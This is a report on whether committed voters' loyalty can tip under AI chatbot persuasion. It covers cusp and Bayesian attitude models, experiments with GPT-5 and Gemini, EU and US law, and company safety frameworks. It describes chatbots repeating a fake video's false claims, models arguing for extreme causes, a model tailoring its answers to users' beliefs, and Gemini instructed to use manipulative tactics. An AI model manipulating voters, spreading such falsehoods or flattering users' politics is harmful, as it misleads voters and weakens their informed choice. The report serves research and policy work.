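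*Consensus Formation Among Mobile Agents in Networks of Heterogeneous Interaction Venues* (2023) applies the model to groups of people and gives the example of eating meat. The network might include a love of steak, a habit of eating burgers and the belief that meat doesn't affect the climate. Someone who rarely thinks about the subject can believe that meat harms the climate and still eat lots of burgers. The more attention they give it, the harder the contradiction is to tolerate.

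The model measures contradiction with a misalignment score. Each element counts as +1 if it holds for the person and −1 if it doesn't:

misalignment = −(sum of outside pressure × element) − (sum of link strength × element × element, over all linked pairs)

Suppose a voter has three beliefs about her candidate: that she is honest, that she is competent and that she cares about ordinary people. All three pairs have links of strength 1, and bad news pushes against each belief equally. Here are the misalignment scores:

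| Beliefs about the candidate | No bad news | Bad news of strength 1 | Bad news of strength 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three favorable | −3 | 0 | 4.5 |
| One unfavorable | 1 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Two unfavorable | 1 | 0 | −1.5 |
| All three unfavorable | −3 | −6 | −10.5 |

With bad news of strength 1, the voter would have the fewest contradictions if she gave up all three beliefs. But giving up just the first would raise her contradiction score from 0 to 2, so if she changes one belief at a time and can't tolerate more contradiction, she keeps them all. Once the bad news is stronger than 2, every step lowers the score, and she gives up the three beliefs one after another. An observer would see no change for a long time and then a collapse.

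Voters who are inattentive or whose beliefs are weakly linked can tolerate some contradiction, so their beliefs can change separately. Bob, the Trump supporter in Dalege and colleagues' example, has weakly linked beliefs.

### The cusp equation

Real attitudes have many more elements, so *The polarization within and across individuals* (2020), by van der Maas and two colleagues, approximates the behavior of the whole network with a single equation, called the cusp:

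I + kx − x³ = 0

Here x is the person's opinion, positive if it is favorable and negative if it is unfavorable. I is the information the person has met, again positive or negative. The remaining quantity, k, is how far the person's involvement in the subject is above a critical level. The table shows the opinions of three voters as the information against their candidate increases:

| Contrary information | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.4 |
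|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below the critical level (k = −1) | 0 | −0.19 | −0.28 | −0.34 | −0.36 |
| Above it (k = 1) | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.63 | −1.16 |
| Further above it (k = 2) | 1.41 | 1.36 | 1.33 | 1.31 | 1.30 |

The uninvolved voter's opinion shifts steadily. The second voter holds a favorable opinion until the contrary information reaches a level between 0.38 and 0.4, then turns strongly against the candidate. By then, the third voter's opinion has barely changed.

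The flip comes where the favorable solution of the equation disappears. There, the slope of the left-hand side is zero, so k − 3x² = 0 and x = √(k/3). Putting that back into the equation gives the amount of contrary information that makes an opinion flip:

flip point = 2k^(3/2) ÷ (3√3)

This is about 0.385 at k = 1 and 1.09 at k = 2. Doubling k therefore makes the voter almost three times as hard to flip. It also makes the flip larger, with the opinion dropping from 0.58 to −1.15 at k = 1 and from 0.82 to −1.63 at k = 2.

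### Why a flip is hard to undo

If someone retracts all the bad news after the second voter has flipped, I returns to 0, but her opinion recovers only from −1.16 to −1. To win her back, the candidate needs enough favorable information to raise I to 0.385, which is 0.77 above the point where she flipped. For a voter with k = 2, the swing is 2.18. This dependence on a person's previous opinion is called hysteresis. It makes high involvement a risky kind of protection, because an involved voter whom a chatbot converted with false claims would stay converted after learning that they were false.

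The voter can also come back by losing interest. If her involvement drops to k = −1 and there is no news either way, her opinion returns to 0. *Polarisation in increasingly connected societies* (2025) describes a related model in which involvement fades with time and people with extreme opinions drift back to neutral. A flip during a heated campaign might therefore wear off after the election.

In the cusp equation, bad news never improves an opinion while involvement stays the same. The second voter likes her candidate slightly less with each step before she flips. In the curve that Redlawsk and colleagues fitted to data from their mock primary, however, a little bad news raised a favorite's rating.

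But bad news can also make people care more. Suppose a critical story adds 0.3 of contrary information and also raises a voter's k from 1 to 2. Her opinion becomes more favorable, rising from 1.00 to 1.33. The model can therefore produce backfire even if nobody searches for counterarguments. Velez and Liu found no such hardening after calm arguments on the issues people cared about most, though these people may already have cared about as much as they could.

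The numbers have no natural units, so a flip point of 0.385 doesn't mean 38.5 percent bad news or any particular number of arguments. Nobody can look up a voter's k, either. The equation predicts the shape of attitude change, but a campaign couldn't use it to work out how long its chatbot would have to argue.

### What the tests found

The first test of these models is whether people have more extreme opinions on issues that matter to them. Latané and a colleague found that they did on 14 political issues. But people who were more involved in politics in general didn't have more extreme opinions on specific issues. Neither did strong partisans, although they were more extreme in how liberal or conservative they were overall. If only important opinions change suddenly, a strong partisan's opinion on housing or trade may change as gradually as anyone else's.

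Van der Maas and his colleagues tested the theory more directly in *Sudden transitions in attitudes* (2003). They looked for catastrophe flags, signs that a system may follow a cusp, such as two peaks in the distribution of opinions, a nearly empty middle, sudden jumps and hysteresis. They also fitted cusp models to large datasets on political attitudes. The results supported the general theory, in which change depends on involvement and information.

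However, they suspected that involvement was correlated with the attitudes themselves, and called for better measures of both involvement and information. This matters because the cusp model treats involvement as a cause separate from the opinion. If people say they are involved because they feel strongly, finding extreme opinions among involved people shows very little.

Hoffstadt and colleagues ran a much broader test in *Involvement as a Polarizing Factor* (2025), using five large representative surveys from 79 countries. Involvement was again associated with extreme opinions. On COVID-19 vaccines, the data also matched the model's other predictions. On general political orientation and attitudes toward the European Union, involvement either made no difference to the patterns in the data or was associated with patterns that contradicted the model.

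The difference may come from how specific the subject is. People had to decide whether to get a vaccine, which could make their beliefs about it more consistent. Someone can call themselves moderately left-wing for decades without having to make a similar decision. Party loyalty resembles both, because a voter has to choose a candidate but can have mixed feelings about the party. The results on political orientation are probably more relevant, and they give little reason to expect loyal voters' attitudes to change as the cusp model predicts.

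In *Networks of Beliefs*, Dalege, Galesic and Olsson (2024) tested the idea that people make their beliefs consistent only when they attend to the inconsistency, a step that comes before any sudden change in attitude. Two surveys, of 973 and 669 people, supported this idea, but beliefs can become consistent gradually, so the surveys don't show that attitudes change suddenly. Their network of beliefs also includes what people think their friends believe. A voter who accepts a chatbot's case against her candidate may still feel torn because everyone she knows supports him. If she attends mostly to that conflict, she could return to her old view without hearing a new argument for it.

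### Two peaks don't show that anyone jumped

Much of this evidence concerns how opinions are distributed across a population, while a tipping point is something that happens to a person. Suppose 100 voters rate a candidate in January and again in June. Both times, 50 rate her at 10 out of 100 and 50 rate her at 90. There are at least three ways this could have happened:

- Nobody changed their mind.
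- Five people on each side switched in a single day.
- Five people on each side moved about 16 points a month until they reached the other side.

The ratings for the whole group look the same in all three cases. Even a researcher who tracked each voter's ratings would have to ask for them more often to tell the second case from the third.

Two peaks can also form without any cusp. In a country full of people like Anna and Ben, the two newspaper readers in the earlier example, the distribution of opinion would have two peaks and an empty middle even if everyone followed Bayes' rule.

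### A smooth belief and a sudden vote

Bayesian updating can even produce something that looks like a tipping point in one person. Imagine a voter who is 95 percent sure that her candidate is the better choice. She then hears a series of independent criticisms, each with a likelihood ratio of 0.7, meaning that it is 0.7 times as likely to turn up if her candidate is better as if the rival is. Her odds start at 19 to 1, and each criticism multiplies them by 0.7:

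| Criticisms heard | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure that her candidate is better | 95% | 90% | 82% | 69% | 52% | 43% | 21% |

Suppose a voter gives equal weight to each of nine criticisms of her candidate, and it takes all nine to make her think the other candidate is probably better. If she votes for whichever candidate she thinks is probably better, she stays loyal through eight criticisms and switches at the ninth. Someone who asked only how she would vote would wrongly conclude that she had ignored the first eight and then suddenly changed her mind.

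Her belief in her candidate also seems to fall faster as the criticisms accumulate. The first two together lower it by less than 5 percentage points, while the ninth alone lowers it by 9, because the same change in the odds moves a belief less near 95 percent than near 50.

Firmer voters take longer to switch in this account too. At the same ratio, someone who starts at 80 percent switches after 4 criticisms, and someone who starts at 99 percent switches after 13. The observation that committed people hold out longer and then give way therefore fits both models, so it isn't evidence for the cusp.

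The two models differ most clearly in what it takes to win back a voter who has switched. After the ninth criticism, one equally strong argument in her old candidate's favor returns the Bayesian voter to 52 percent, and she votes for him again. In the cusp model, an involved voter who has switched needs much more than one such argument to switch back.

### How to tell them apart

Group averages wouldn't show whether each person's attitude changed suddenly or gradually, even if researchers gave randomly chosen groups different amounts of contrary information, such as 0, 3, 6, 9 or 12 arguments. Suppose ten voters all rate a candidate at 90, and each drops straight to 10 at a different point, the first after one argument, the second after two and so on. Their average falls by 8 points per argument, forming a straight line even though every voter changed suddenly. The averages in the mock primary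 have the same weakness.

Looking at the spread of opinions within each group would help more. If everyone starts near 90 and opinions change smoothly, a larger dose should move the whole group down through the middle of the scale. If individuals change suddenly, their opinions should cluster around two points with few in between, and a larger dose should put more people at the lower point.

Researchers could also ask people for their opinion after every argument, to see whether they pass through the middle, but asking may change the answer. *Unfreezing attitudes*, a proposal for an experiment on the Ising model, points out that a survey question makes people think about the subject, which raises their involvement and may "freeze" their opinion before the persuasion begins. In the cusp equation, a voter with k = 0.5 flips when contrary information reaches about 0.14. A message worth 0.3 would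 therefore flip her, but not if the first survey question had already raised her k to 1.

The proposal describes seven groups that differ in whether and when they answer questions. Some would answer before the message, some long before it, some only afterwards, and some both right after it and again later. If questions freeze opinions, people who answer beforehand should move less. Most of the AI experiments ask for people's opinions before the conversation, so they might then understate how far a chatbot could move involved people who hadn't just taken a survey. Questions asked afterwards could preserve a change that would otherwise fade.

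A reversal test would be the most informative. After moving people with contrary arguments, researchers would give them equally strong arguments for their original side, one at a time, and check whether their attitudes return by the same path. They would need a comparison group that received no further arguments, because opinions may drift back without them. They should also raise involvement in a randomly chosen subset of people, since the cusp model predicts hysteresis, a different path back, only above a critical level of involvement.

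Van der Maas is more confident in the existing methods. In *Epilogue*, the last chapter of a textbook, he argues that catastrophe flags and statistical fitting answer the main criticisms of catastrophe theory in the social sciences. But in *Cascading transitions in psych-social systems*, he writes that researchers can't yet predict or control psychological tipping points, partly because they lack explanatory mathematical models.

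### What happens as an AI conversation goes on

Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, asked people for their opinion after every message from a chatbot. GPT-5 argued against their starting view, usually for four turns, on claims such as that social media make people stupid. The researchers sorted people's paths into two groups. The 44 people in one group barely moved, ending about 4 points out of 100 closer to GPT-5's side. The 40 people in the other moved a long way early on, then drifted part of the way back and settled about 44 points closer than where they started.

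This looks a little like the cusp model, with some people holding firm and others shifting abruptly. But the sorting method divides people into groups even when there is no natural gap between them. If people's movements were spread evenly from 0 to 60 points, splitting people at the midpoint would give two groups averaging 15 and 45. Moore and colleagues say that their groups mostly reflect how far people moved overall, and that they need more data to distinguish the shapes of the paths. The drift back also fits the cusp model poorly, because GPT-5 was still pushing in the same direction.

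Moore and colleagues also built a simulated listener from a network of beliefs that each argument nudges up or down by Bayesian rules. Another AI model judged its conversations about as humanlike as real ones (81 and 80 out of 100), while an ordinary language model playing the listener scored 65. Gradual updating can therefore produce realistic-looking conversations. However, the Bayesian listener was barely better than the others at matching real people's answers, and Moore and colleagues didn't build a cusp version to compare it with.

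Other studies of long conversations mostly show saturation, with most of the change happening in the early turns. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), people rated how far they accepted an AI's argument after each of five turns. In the ordinary version, acceptance rose gradually at first, but the differences between turns three and four and between turns four and five could be due to chance. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) followed people and chatbots through much longer discussions. The share of people who changed their position, or how strongly they held it, fell toward zero over the discussion, and from turn 21 most people changed neither.

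The first of these studies also produced sudden rises in people's acceptance, which came as soon as a second AI in the conversation said the argument had persuaded it. The cause was sudden too, so this isn't a tipping point in the sense of the cusp. But it fits the idea in *Networks of Beliefs* that people adjust their opinions to what others around them seem to think.

If people update their beliefs as Bayesians, persuasion should saturate once the persuader starts repeating itself, because hearing the same argument twice adds no evidence. A model that can produce more distinct arguments might take longer to reach that point. *Ψ-Bench* (2026) tested models in six-turn persuasive dialogues. Stronger models' scores kept improving as the dialogue went on, while weaker models' scores leveled off sooner, and the smaller models sometimes repeated their arguments. But an AI judge gave the scores,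 so they measure how good the persuasion looked to the judge, not whether anyone's opinion changed.

None of these studies focused on firm partisans or on loyalty to a candidate. If a committed voter's opinion stopped changing after the first few turns, it might have settled for good. Under the cusp model, it could also have stopped changing because the chatbot ran out of new material just before she would have switched sides.

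### Repeated conversations over weeks

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* found no sign that the effect of contrary information builds up over many conversations with a familiar assistant. The researchers asked about basic income in seven weekly surveys, and the effect was indistinguishable from zero in each. They also used people's earlier conversations to predict who would give the assistant the most openings to argue. The third predicted to give the most averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third predicted to give the fewest, but the assistant had no larger effect on their views.

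The doses were very small, though. Sentences that mentioned basic income totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the openly persuasive chat. Few Americans have firm views on basic income, so the cusp model would predict small, gradual changes anyway.

A further analysis suggests that the effect faded quickly. It was 0.099 standard deviations among people who had given the assistant an opening within a day of the final survey, 0.059 among those who had within a week, and 0.034 overall. These groups depended on what people happened to talk about, so the comparison isn't randomized. But fading would make a tipping point much harder to reach. If an assistant adds 0.1 of contrary information each week and half the total fades before the next week, the total rises toward 0.2 and never reaches the 0.385 that would flip a voter with k = 1.

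People may also become warier with experience. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), a language model became steadily less persuasive as the experiment continued. People complied less and less with a model that was misleading them, but their compliance with a truthful one stayed the same. This kind of wariness protects people because it doesn't make them less willing to follow good advice.

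On the other hand, Akbulut and colleagues found that people came to see the AI as more competent and useful, and felt closer to it, from one session to the next, whether or not it had personal information about them. A voter whose trust in an assistant grows similarly from week to week might give its later political arguments more weight.

*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) provides published data that could help test these models. In the study, 770 Italian adults talked to the same AI about the same topic (climate change, math anxiety or health misinformation) once a week for four weeks, with ten turns per session. After each session, they reported how much their opinion had changed and how firmly they still held their original view. Other researchers can use these answers to look for people who held steady for three weeks and then changed their view. But the study had no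 group without a persuasive conversation, and people are poor judges of how much they have changed, as the rerun of the death penalty experiment showed.

### Do the changes reverse?

Hysteresis implies that a converted person stays converted until something pushes them back. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that only about 14 percent of the AI's original effect remained when researchers returned to 2,782 people between 5 and 10 months after a persuasive conversation. Most people evidently hadn't flipped to a new, stable position, although the average could hide a few who had.

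Costello, Pennycook and Rand found that the drop in conspiracy beliefs lasted at least two months, which fits hysteresis better. It also fits Bayesian updating, since someone who has learned that the evidence for a theory is bad has no reason to believe it again without better evidence. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to argue for the conspiracy theory afterwards and see how easily the belief came back.

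In an experiment by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, an AI promoted a conspiracy theory and then corrected the false claims it had used. The corrections easily reversed the change in people's beliefs, with no sign of hysteresis, in which a changed attitude resists changing back. But these people had started out unsure, and the cusp model also predicts that people with little involvement in an issue will change back as easily as they changed. Repeating the experiment with firm partisans would be a much harder test for both models. An AI would first argue them out of supporting their candidate and then try to win them back.

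## What should safeguards assume about committed people?

Campaigns and voters already use chatbots, so lawmakers and AI companies have to choose safeguards without knowing exactly how committed people respond or whether their loyalty has a tipping point. Bayar (2026) warns in *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters* that campaign chatbots may give voters false information or make promises that the campaign doesn't endorse. McQue (2026) reports in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that the ordinary chatbots voters consult sometimes recommend candidates and get facts about voting wrong.

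### Immunity, small steps or a tipping point

Safeguards should assume that committed voters can be persuaded. Lin and colleagues' chatbots moved voters who opposed the candidate the chatbots promoted, and even a small effect on committed people can matter because there are so many of them. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 voters are undecided and 800 are committed, and that a chatbot wins over 5 percent of the undecided and 2 percent of the committed. It gains 10 undecided voters and 16 committed ones, so a safeguard that covered only the undecided would miss most of the effect. It would also miss voters who already support the chatbot's candidate and whom the chatbot makes more certain or mobilizes with a false claim.

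If everyone moves by similar small steps, the total effect is roughly:

total persuasion = people reached × conversations per person × average effect of a conversation

Halving any of these factors halves the total, so a regulator would limit reach. It would also require accuracy, so that the steps people do take rest on true claims. This assumption fits the experiments best, though each conversation's effect probably shrinks with repetition and fades over time.

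If people hold firm and then suddenly change their views, what matters is how much contrary information each person has received. For example, a campaign might be able to hold 10,000 conversations. In the small-steps case, each conversation moves a person 1 point. In the tipping case, a person doesn't move until the tenth conversation, then moves 50 points. The table shows the total movement.

| | 10,000 people, one conversation each | 1,000 people, ten conversations each |
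|---|---|---|
| Small steps | 10,000 points | 10,000 points |
| Tipping point | 0 points | 50,000 points |

A cap on the total number of conversations works well if persuasion happens in small steps, but if there is a tipping point, the campaign could stay within the cap and still tip a few people by concentrating on them. A cap of five conversations per person would prevent all the tipping, but if persuasion happens in small steps, the campaign could make up for the cap by talking to more people.

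The evidence for a tipping point is too weak to justify recording every voter's exposure to political arguments. Nobody knows where the tipping point would be, and a record of chatbot conversations would leave out everything the voter heard from friends and the news. A company could instead limit how often its assistant raises politics with the same account, which it could do by counting those occasions without recording the person's opinions.

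### What makes sense under all three

Requiring AI to be accurate makes sense whether or not committed people can be persuaded. If only undecided voters can be, it protects them, and if committed people can be too, fewer of them will be persuaded by falsehoods. In experiments by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, such a requirement weakened the AI's arguments for conspiracy theories more than its arguments against them.

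A chatbot told to be accurate can still present facts selectively or repeat a falsehood found online. On October 20, 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a fake video accused the Democratic Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* links the video to Russia and reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its false claims. Accuracy rules for chatbots in elections therefore need to cover how they check their sources and whether they leave out important evidence on the other side.

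A campaign should also have to disclose its chatbot's instructions and take responsibility for what the chatbot promises. Disclosing the instructions roughly halved persuasion in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, and it doesn't require anyone to know which voters are vulnerable. DiGiuseppe and Robison's bias warnings also made people resist sound arguments, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr didn't test whether disclosure does the same.

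### What the law covers

The European Union's AI Act has banned certain manipulative uses of AI since February 2, 2025, with penalties of up to 7 percent of a company's global annual turnover, according to Evans and Nance, two lawyers at Norton Rose Fulbright. The ban applies only when the AI uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision. The AI must also lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

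The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how to apply the ban. They distinguish prohibited manipulation from "lawful persuasion", as the legal blog Inside Privacy notes. A chatbot that openly argues for a candidate with accurate evidence is almost certainly lawful. One that hides its purpose and invents evidence is more likely to fall under the ban, but a regulator would still have to show significant harm, and it is unclear whether changing someone's vote would count.

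A separate ban covers AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It doesn't list strong party loyalty. The Act also classifies AI intended to influence how people vote as high-risk, which subjects it to duties such as risk management but doesn't ban it. In November 2025, the Commission's Digital Omnibus package proposed postponing the high-risk duties. That initial proposal didn't change the bans, though some political groups in the European Parliament and several governments wanted changes, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

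The EU's regulation on political advertising deals more directly with campaigns. It has applied in full since October 10, 2025, according to the European Commission's *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*. Advertisers must label political ads and say who paid for them. The law firm Osborne Clarke (2025) says the rules apply to ads in any medium that people see in the EU, wherever the sponsor is based.

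The regulation also limits the use of personal data to target online political ads. MEMO 98's *[TTPA] Transparency and Targeting of Political Advertising* lists the main conditions:

- The advertiser must have collected the data from the person.
- The person must have given explicit and separate consent to its use for political advertising.
- The advertiser can't use sensitive data, such as political opinions or ethnic origin, for profiling.
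- The advertiser can't use the data of anyone at least a year below voting age.

How these limits apply to a conversation is less clear. According to the European Union's text, targeting can rely on inferred data about political opinions, and a chatbot can infer a voter's party from a few messages. If a campaign's chatbot uses that inference to choose its next argument, this is very like profiling. But the chatbot can also respond to an opinion the voter has just expressed, and it is hard to forbid that without forbidding conversation itself.

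These limits also address a fairly weak form of persuasion, since personalization added much less to persuasiveness than instructions to use facts did in Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues' British experiments. The ban on profiling protects privacy and may stop a campaign from telling different groups contradictory things, but a campaign could obey it and still have a very persuasive chatbot. The rules apply to political advertising, so they don't address an ordinary assistant that agrees with its user's politics without anyone having paid for that.

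American states have mostly passed narrower laws. California's bot law, in effect since 2019, makes it illegal to mislead people about a bot's artificial identity in order to influence their vote. Disclosing that the bot is a bot is enough to comply. Disclosure may do little to reduce persuasion, since identifying the AI made no clear difference in the labeling experiments.

More than half of US states have passed laws on deceptive AI-generated images, audio or video in elections. These laws cover fake evidence, such as a video of a candidate saying something they never said, but not a chatbot's arguments. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down two California laws of this kind, one for violating free speech and the other for conflicting with a federal law that protects online platforms. A broader Texas AI law, in effect since January 2026, bans developing or deploying AI with the intent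 to encourage self-harm, violence or crime, but it doesn't cover ordinary political persuasion. A US law that limited accurate political arguments would probably face a serious free-speech challenge.

### How AI companies treat persuasion

AI companies have two main ways to control political persuasion. A usage policy sets out what customers may do with a model. A frontier safety framework commits the company to testing its most advanced models for specific dangers and to adding protections if a model becomes too capable.

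In April 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its Preparedness Framework. The first version tracked it alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI said it would instead handle persuasion through its Model Spec (its published rules for how models should behave), restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

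Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader social and regulatory issue. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI hadn't even kept persuasion as a research category, which covers possible dangers it is still studying. OpenAI was still using its Preparedness Framework in August 2026, when it applied the framework to the hacking abilities of its upcoming model Astra (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI, 2026).

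Restrictions on campaigning could stop a party from using ChatGPT to canvass voters, if OpenAI detects the use. They don't measure how persuasive a new model can be, and they don't apply to a partisan who asks ChatGPT about politics and gets answers that agree with their views.

Google, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025). The current *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, sets a critical level for models that could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts over the course of interactions and so add to harm on a severe scale. Google calls this level exploratory and the research behind it "nascent".

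Google recommends only moderately strict security against theft for models that reach the level, partly because it expects that the harm will develop slowly and that society can defend itself. That reasoning fits gradual changes in opinion better than a tipping point. If many people were close to tipping, their opinions could look stable until shortly before a large change.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) includes an assessment of harmful manipulation, with independent external testing. Its section on how well misuse safeguards work covers cybersecurity and chemical and biological threats, but has no part on manipulation.

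Companies' models also differ in which persuasion requests they comply with. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) found in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* that recent GPT and Claude models almost never agreed to argue for extreme causes such as radicalization, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request. On controversial or conspiratorial topics that were not extreme, models from all three companies had tried to persuade nearly every time in August 2025. A model's refusals on extreme topics are therefore weak evidence of whether it would argue for a tax plan or a candidate. Anthropic's usage policy has allowed more political content since September 2025, when the company replaced a broad ban on campaign material with narrower bans on deception and voter targeting.

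Tests of political even-handedness usually check whether a model treats the two sides alike. In November 2025, Anthropic described a test that gave models matching requests from opposing political perspectives and compared the quality of the answers. A model that flattered Democrats and Republicans equally could score well. A test OpenAI described in October 2025 comes closer to measuring whether a model agrees too readily with its user, because it also checks whether the model echoes and intensifies a question's political slant.

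xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) shows why the choice of test matters. In one test, a user suggested a wrong answer to a factual question, and the model changed its answer only 4 percent of the time. In another, xAI took real conversations and added opposite beliefs, such as that aliens are or aren't real. The model's responses differed substantially in 35 percent of the pairs, about the same as for the earlier Grok 4 (36 percent). A model can therefore resist a user's factual mistakes and still adjust what it says to suit the user's beliefs. Some of those differences may be harmless, though, since a sensible reply to a believer needn't match a sensible reply to a skeptic.

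### How safety tests should change

Some companies test AI persuasion without human participants. xAI uses a game called MakeMeSay, in which one model has 15 turns to trick another into saying a codeword. Grok 4.20 won 8 percent of its games against an older, smaller model, and xAI concluded that its persuasive abilities didn't pose significant risks. But getting a model to say a word is different from changing a voter's mind. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) also tests how well models persuade other models. Such tests are cheap enough to run often, but they can't show how committed people respond.

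Google DeepMind's test with human participants is much better. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) gave 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India information about public policy, finance or health. A third of them read one-sided information cards, and the others talked to Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers instructed Gemini to argue for one side, and in some conversations they also explicitly instructed it to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear.

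The study counts how many people who started out opposed crossed the midpoint of a 0-to-100 scale, and how many who were neutral or already agreed moved further in the AI's direction. On public policy, both versions of the AI outperformed the cards on both measures, so the test can detect hardening as well as conversion.

Counting only those who cross the midpoint still hides a lot of movement among firm opponents. Here are three invented participants who talked to an AI arguing for a policy:

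| | Before | After | Change | Counted as flipped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm opponent | 5 | 40 | 35 | No |
| Moderate opponent | 25 | 45 | 20 | No |
| Wavering opponent | 45 | 55 | 10 | Yes |

A count of flips can include someone who moved slightly across the midpoint but leave out a firm opponent who moved further without crossing it. Reporting only that count would therefore make firm opponents look better protected than they are. Researchers should also report the average change for people at each starting position, compared with similar people in a control group, and separately measure how strongly people identify with their party.

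Testers would need many more participants to do this well. Splitting a sample in half and comparing the effects in the two halves doubles the margin of error. If the difference between strong and weak partisans is half as large as the average effect, the test needs four times the precision, and precision grows only with the square root of the sample:

people needed = 4² = 16 times as many

If 1,000 people are enough to detect an average effect of 4 points, it takes about 16,000 to detect a 2-point difference between strong and weak partisans equally reliably. Companies could share the cost by asking the same questions and pooling their results.

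Testers shouldn't rely on counting manipulative tactics to judge how persuasive an AI is. In the public policy conversations, 30.3 percent of the AI's replies contained such a tactic when it was told to use them, compared with 8.8 percent when it wasn't, yet the two versions were about equally persuasive. Appeals to fear and guilt were even associated with less persuasion, although those tactics weren't assigned at random.

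The biggest gap is that Akbulut and colleagues measured beliefs right after a single conversation, while Google's critical level refers to change over the course of interactions. Their test would miss a tipping point that came at the tenth conversation. It would also miss any fading, so it could exaggerate the danger of an effect that disappears within a week.

A better test would randomly assign people to one conversation or to a series over several weeks. Some would talk to an AI that opposed their views, others to one that agreed with them, and a control group would talk about something else. Testers would then follow everyone for months and measure how widely opinions varied as well as the averages.

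Companies update their models every few months, so such a test would take too long to finish before every release. A company could run the short test before release and the long one on a model already in use, then check whether the new model is much more persuasive in a single conversation. If it is, the company can no longer rely on the older long-term results. Akbulut and colleagues also point out that researchers can't justify causing real harm, so they must quickly correct any false political claims they test, which makes it harder to measure how long the damage would last.

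### What safeguards could cost

A rule that stops AI from changing political beliefs would also stop it from correcting false ones. The conversations that reduced belief in a stolen election were political persuasion, and so were ChatGPT's corrections of economic myths. If a company made its models refuse all such conversations, believers would lose a source of good counterarguments, while people who wanted to mislead them could still use a model without those limits. Requiring accuracy does less harm than banning persuasion because it affects false claims more than true ones.

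Limits on reach apply equally to accurate and inaccurate arguments. They may also favor candidates whom voters already know, since a challenger with a good case and little money might gain the most from a cheap chatbot.

Screening users to find the vulnerable ones could be worse than no protection. Suppose 5,000 of a service's 100,000 users are especially easy to persuade. A screening tool correctly flags 80 percent of them and wrongly flags 10 percent of everyone else:

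4,000 correct flags + 9,500 wrong flags = 13,500 people on the list

Only about 30 percent of the people on the list are vulnerable, so most of the extra protection goes to people who don't need it. But the list would still help a manipulator, because someone on it is about six times as likely to be vulnerable as a user picked at random. A real list would probably be less accurate, since researchers have found few traits that reliably predict who is easy to persuade.

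Companies can run experiments with volunteers to learn which groups need protection, publish the results as averages and delete the individual records. They can apply the same accuracy and disclosure rules to every user, without keeping a list of who is strongly partisan.
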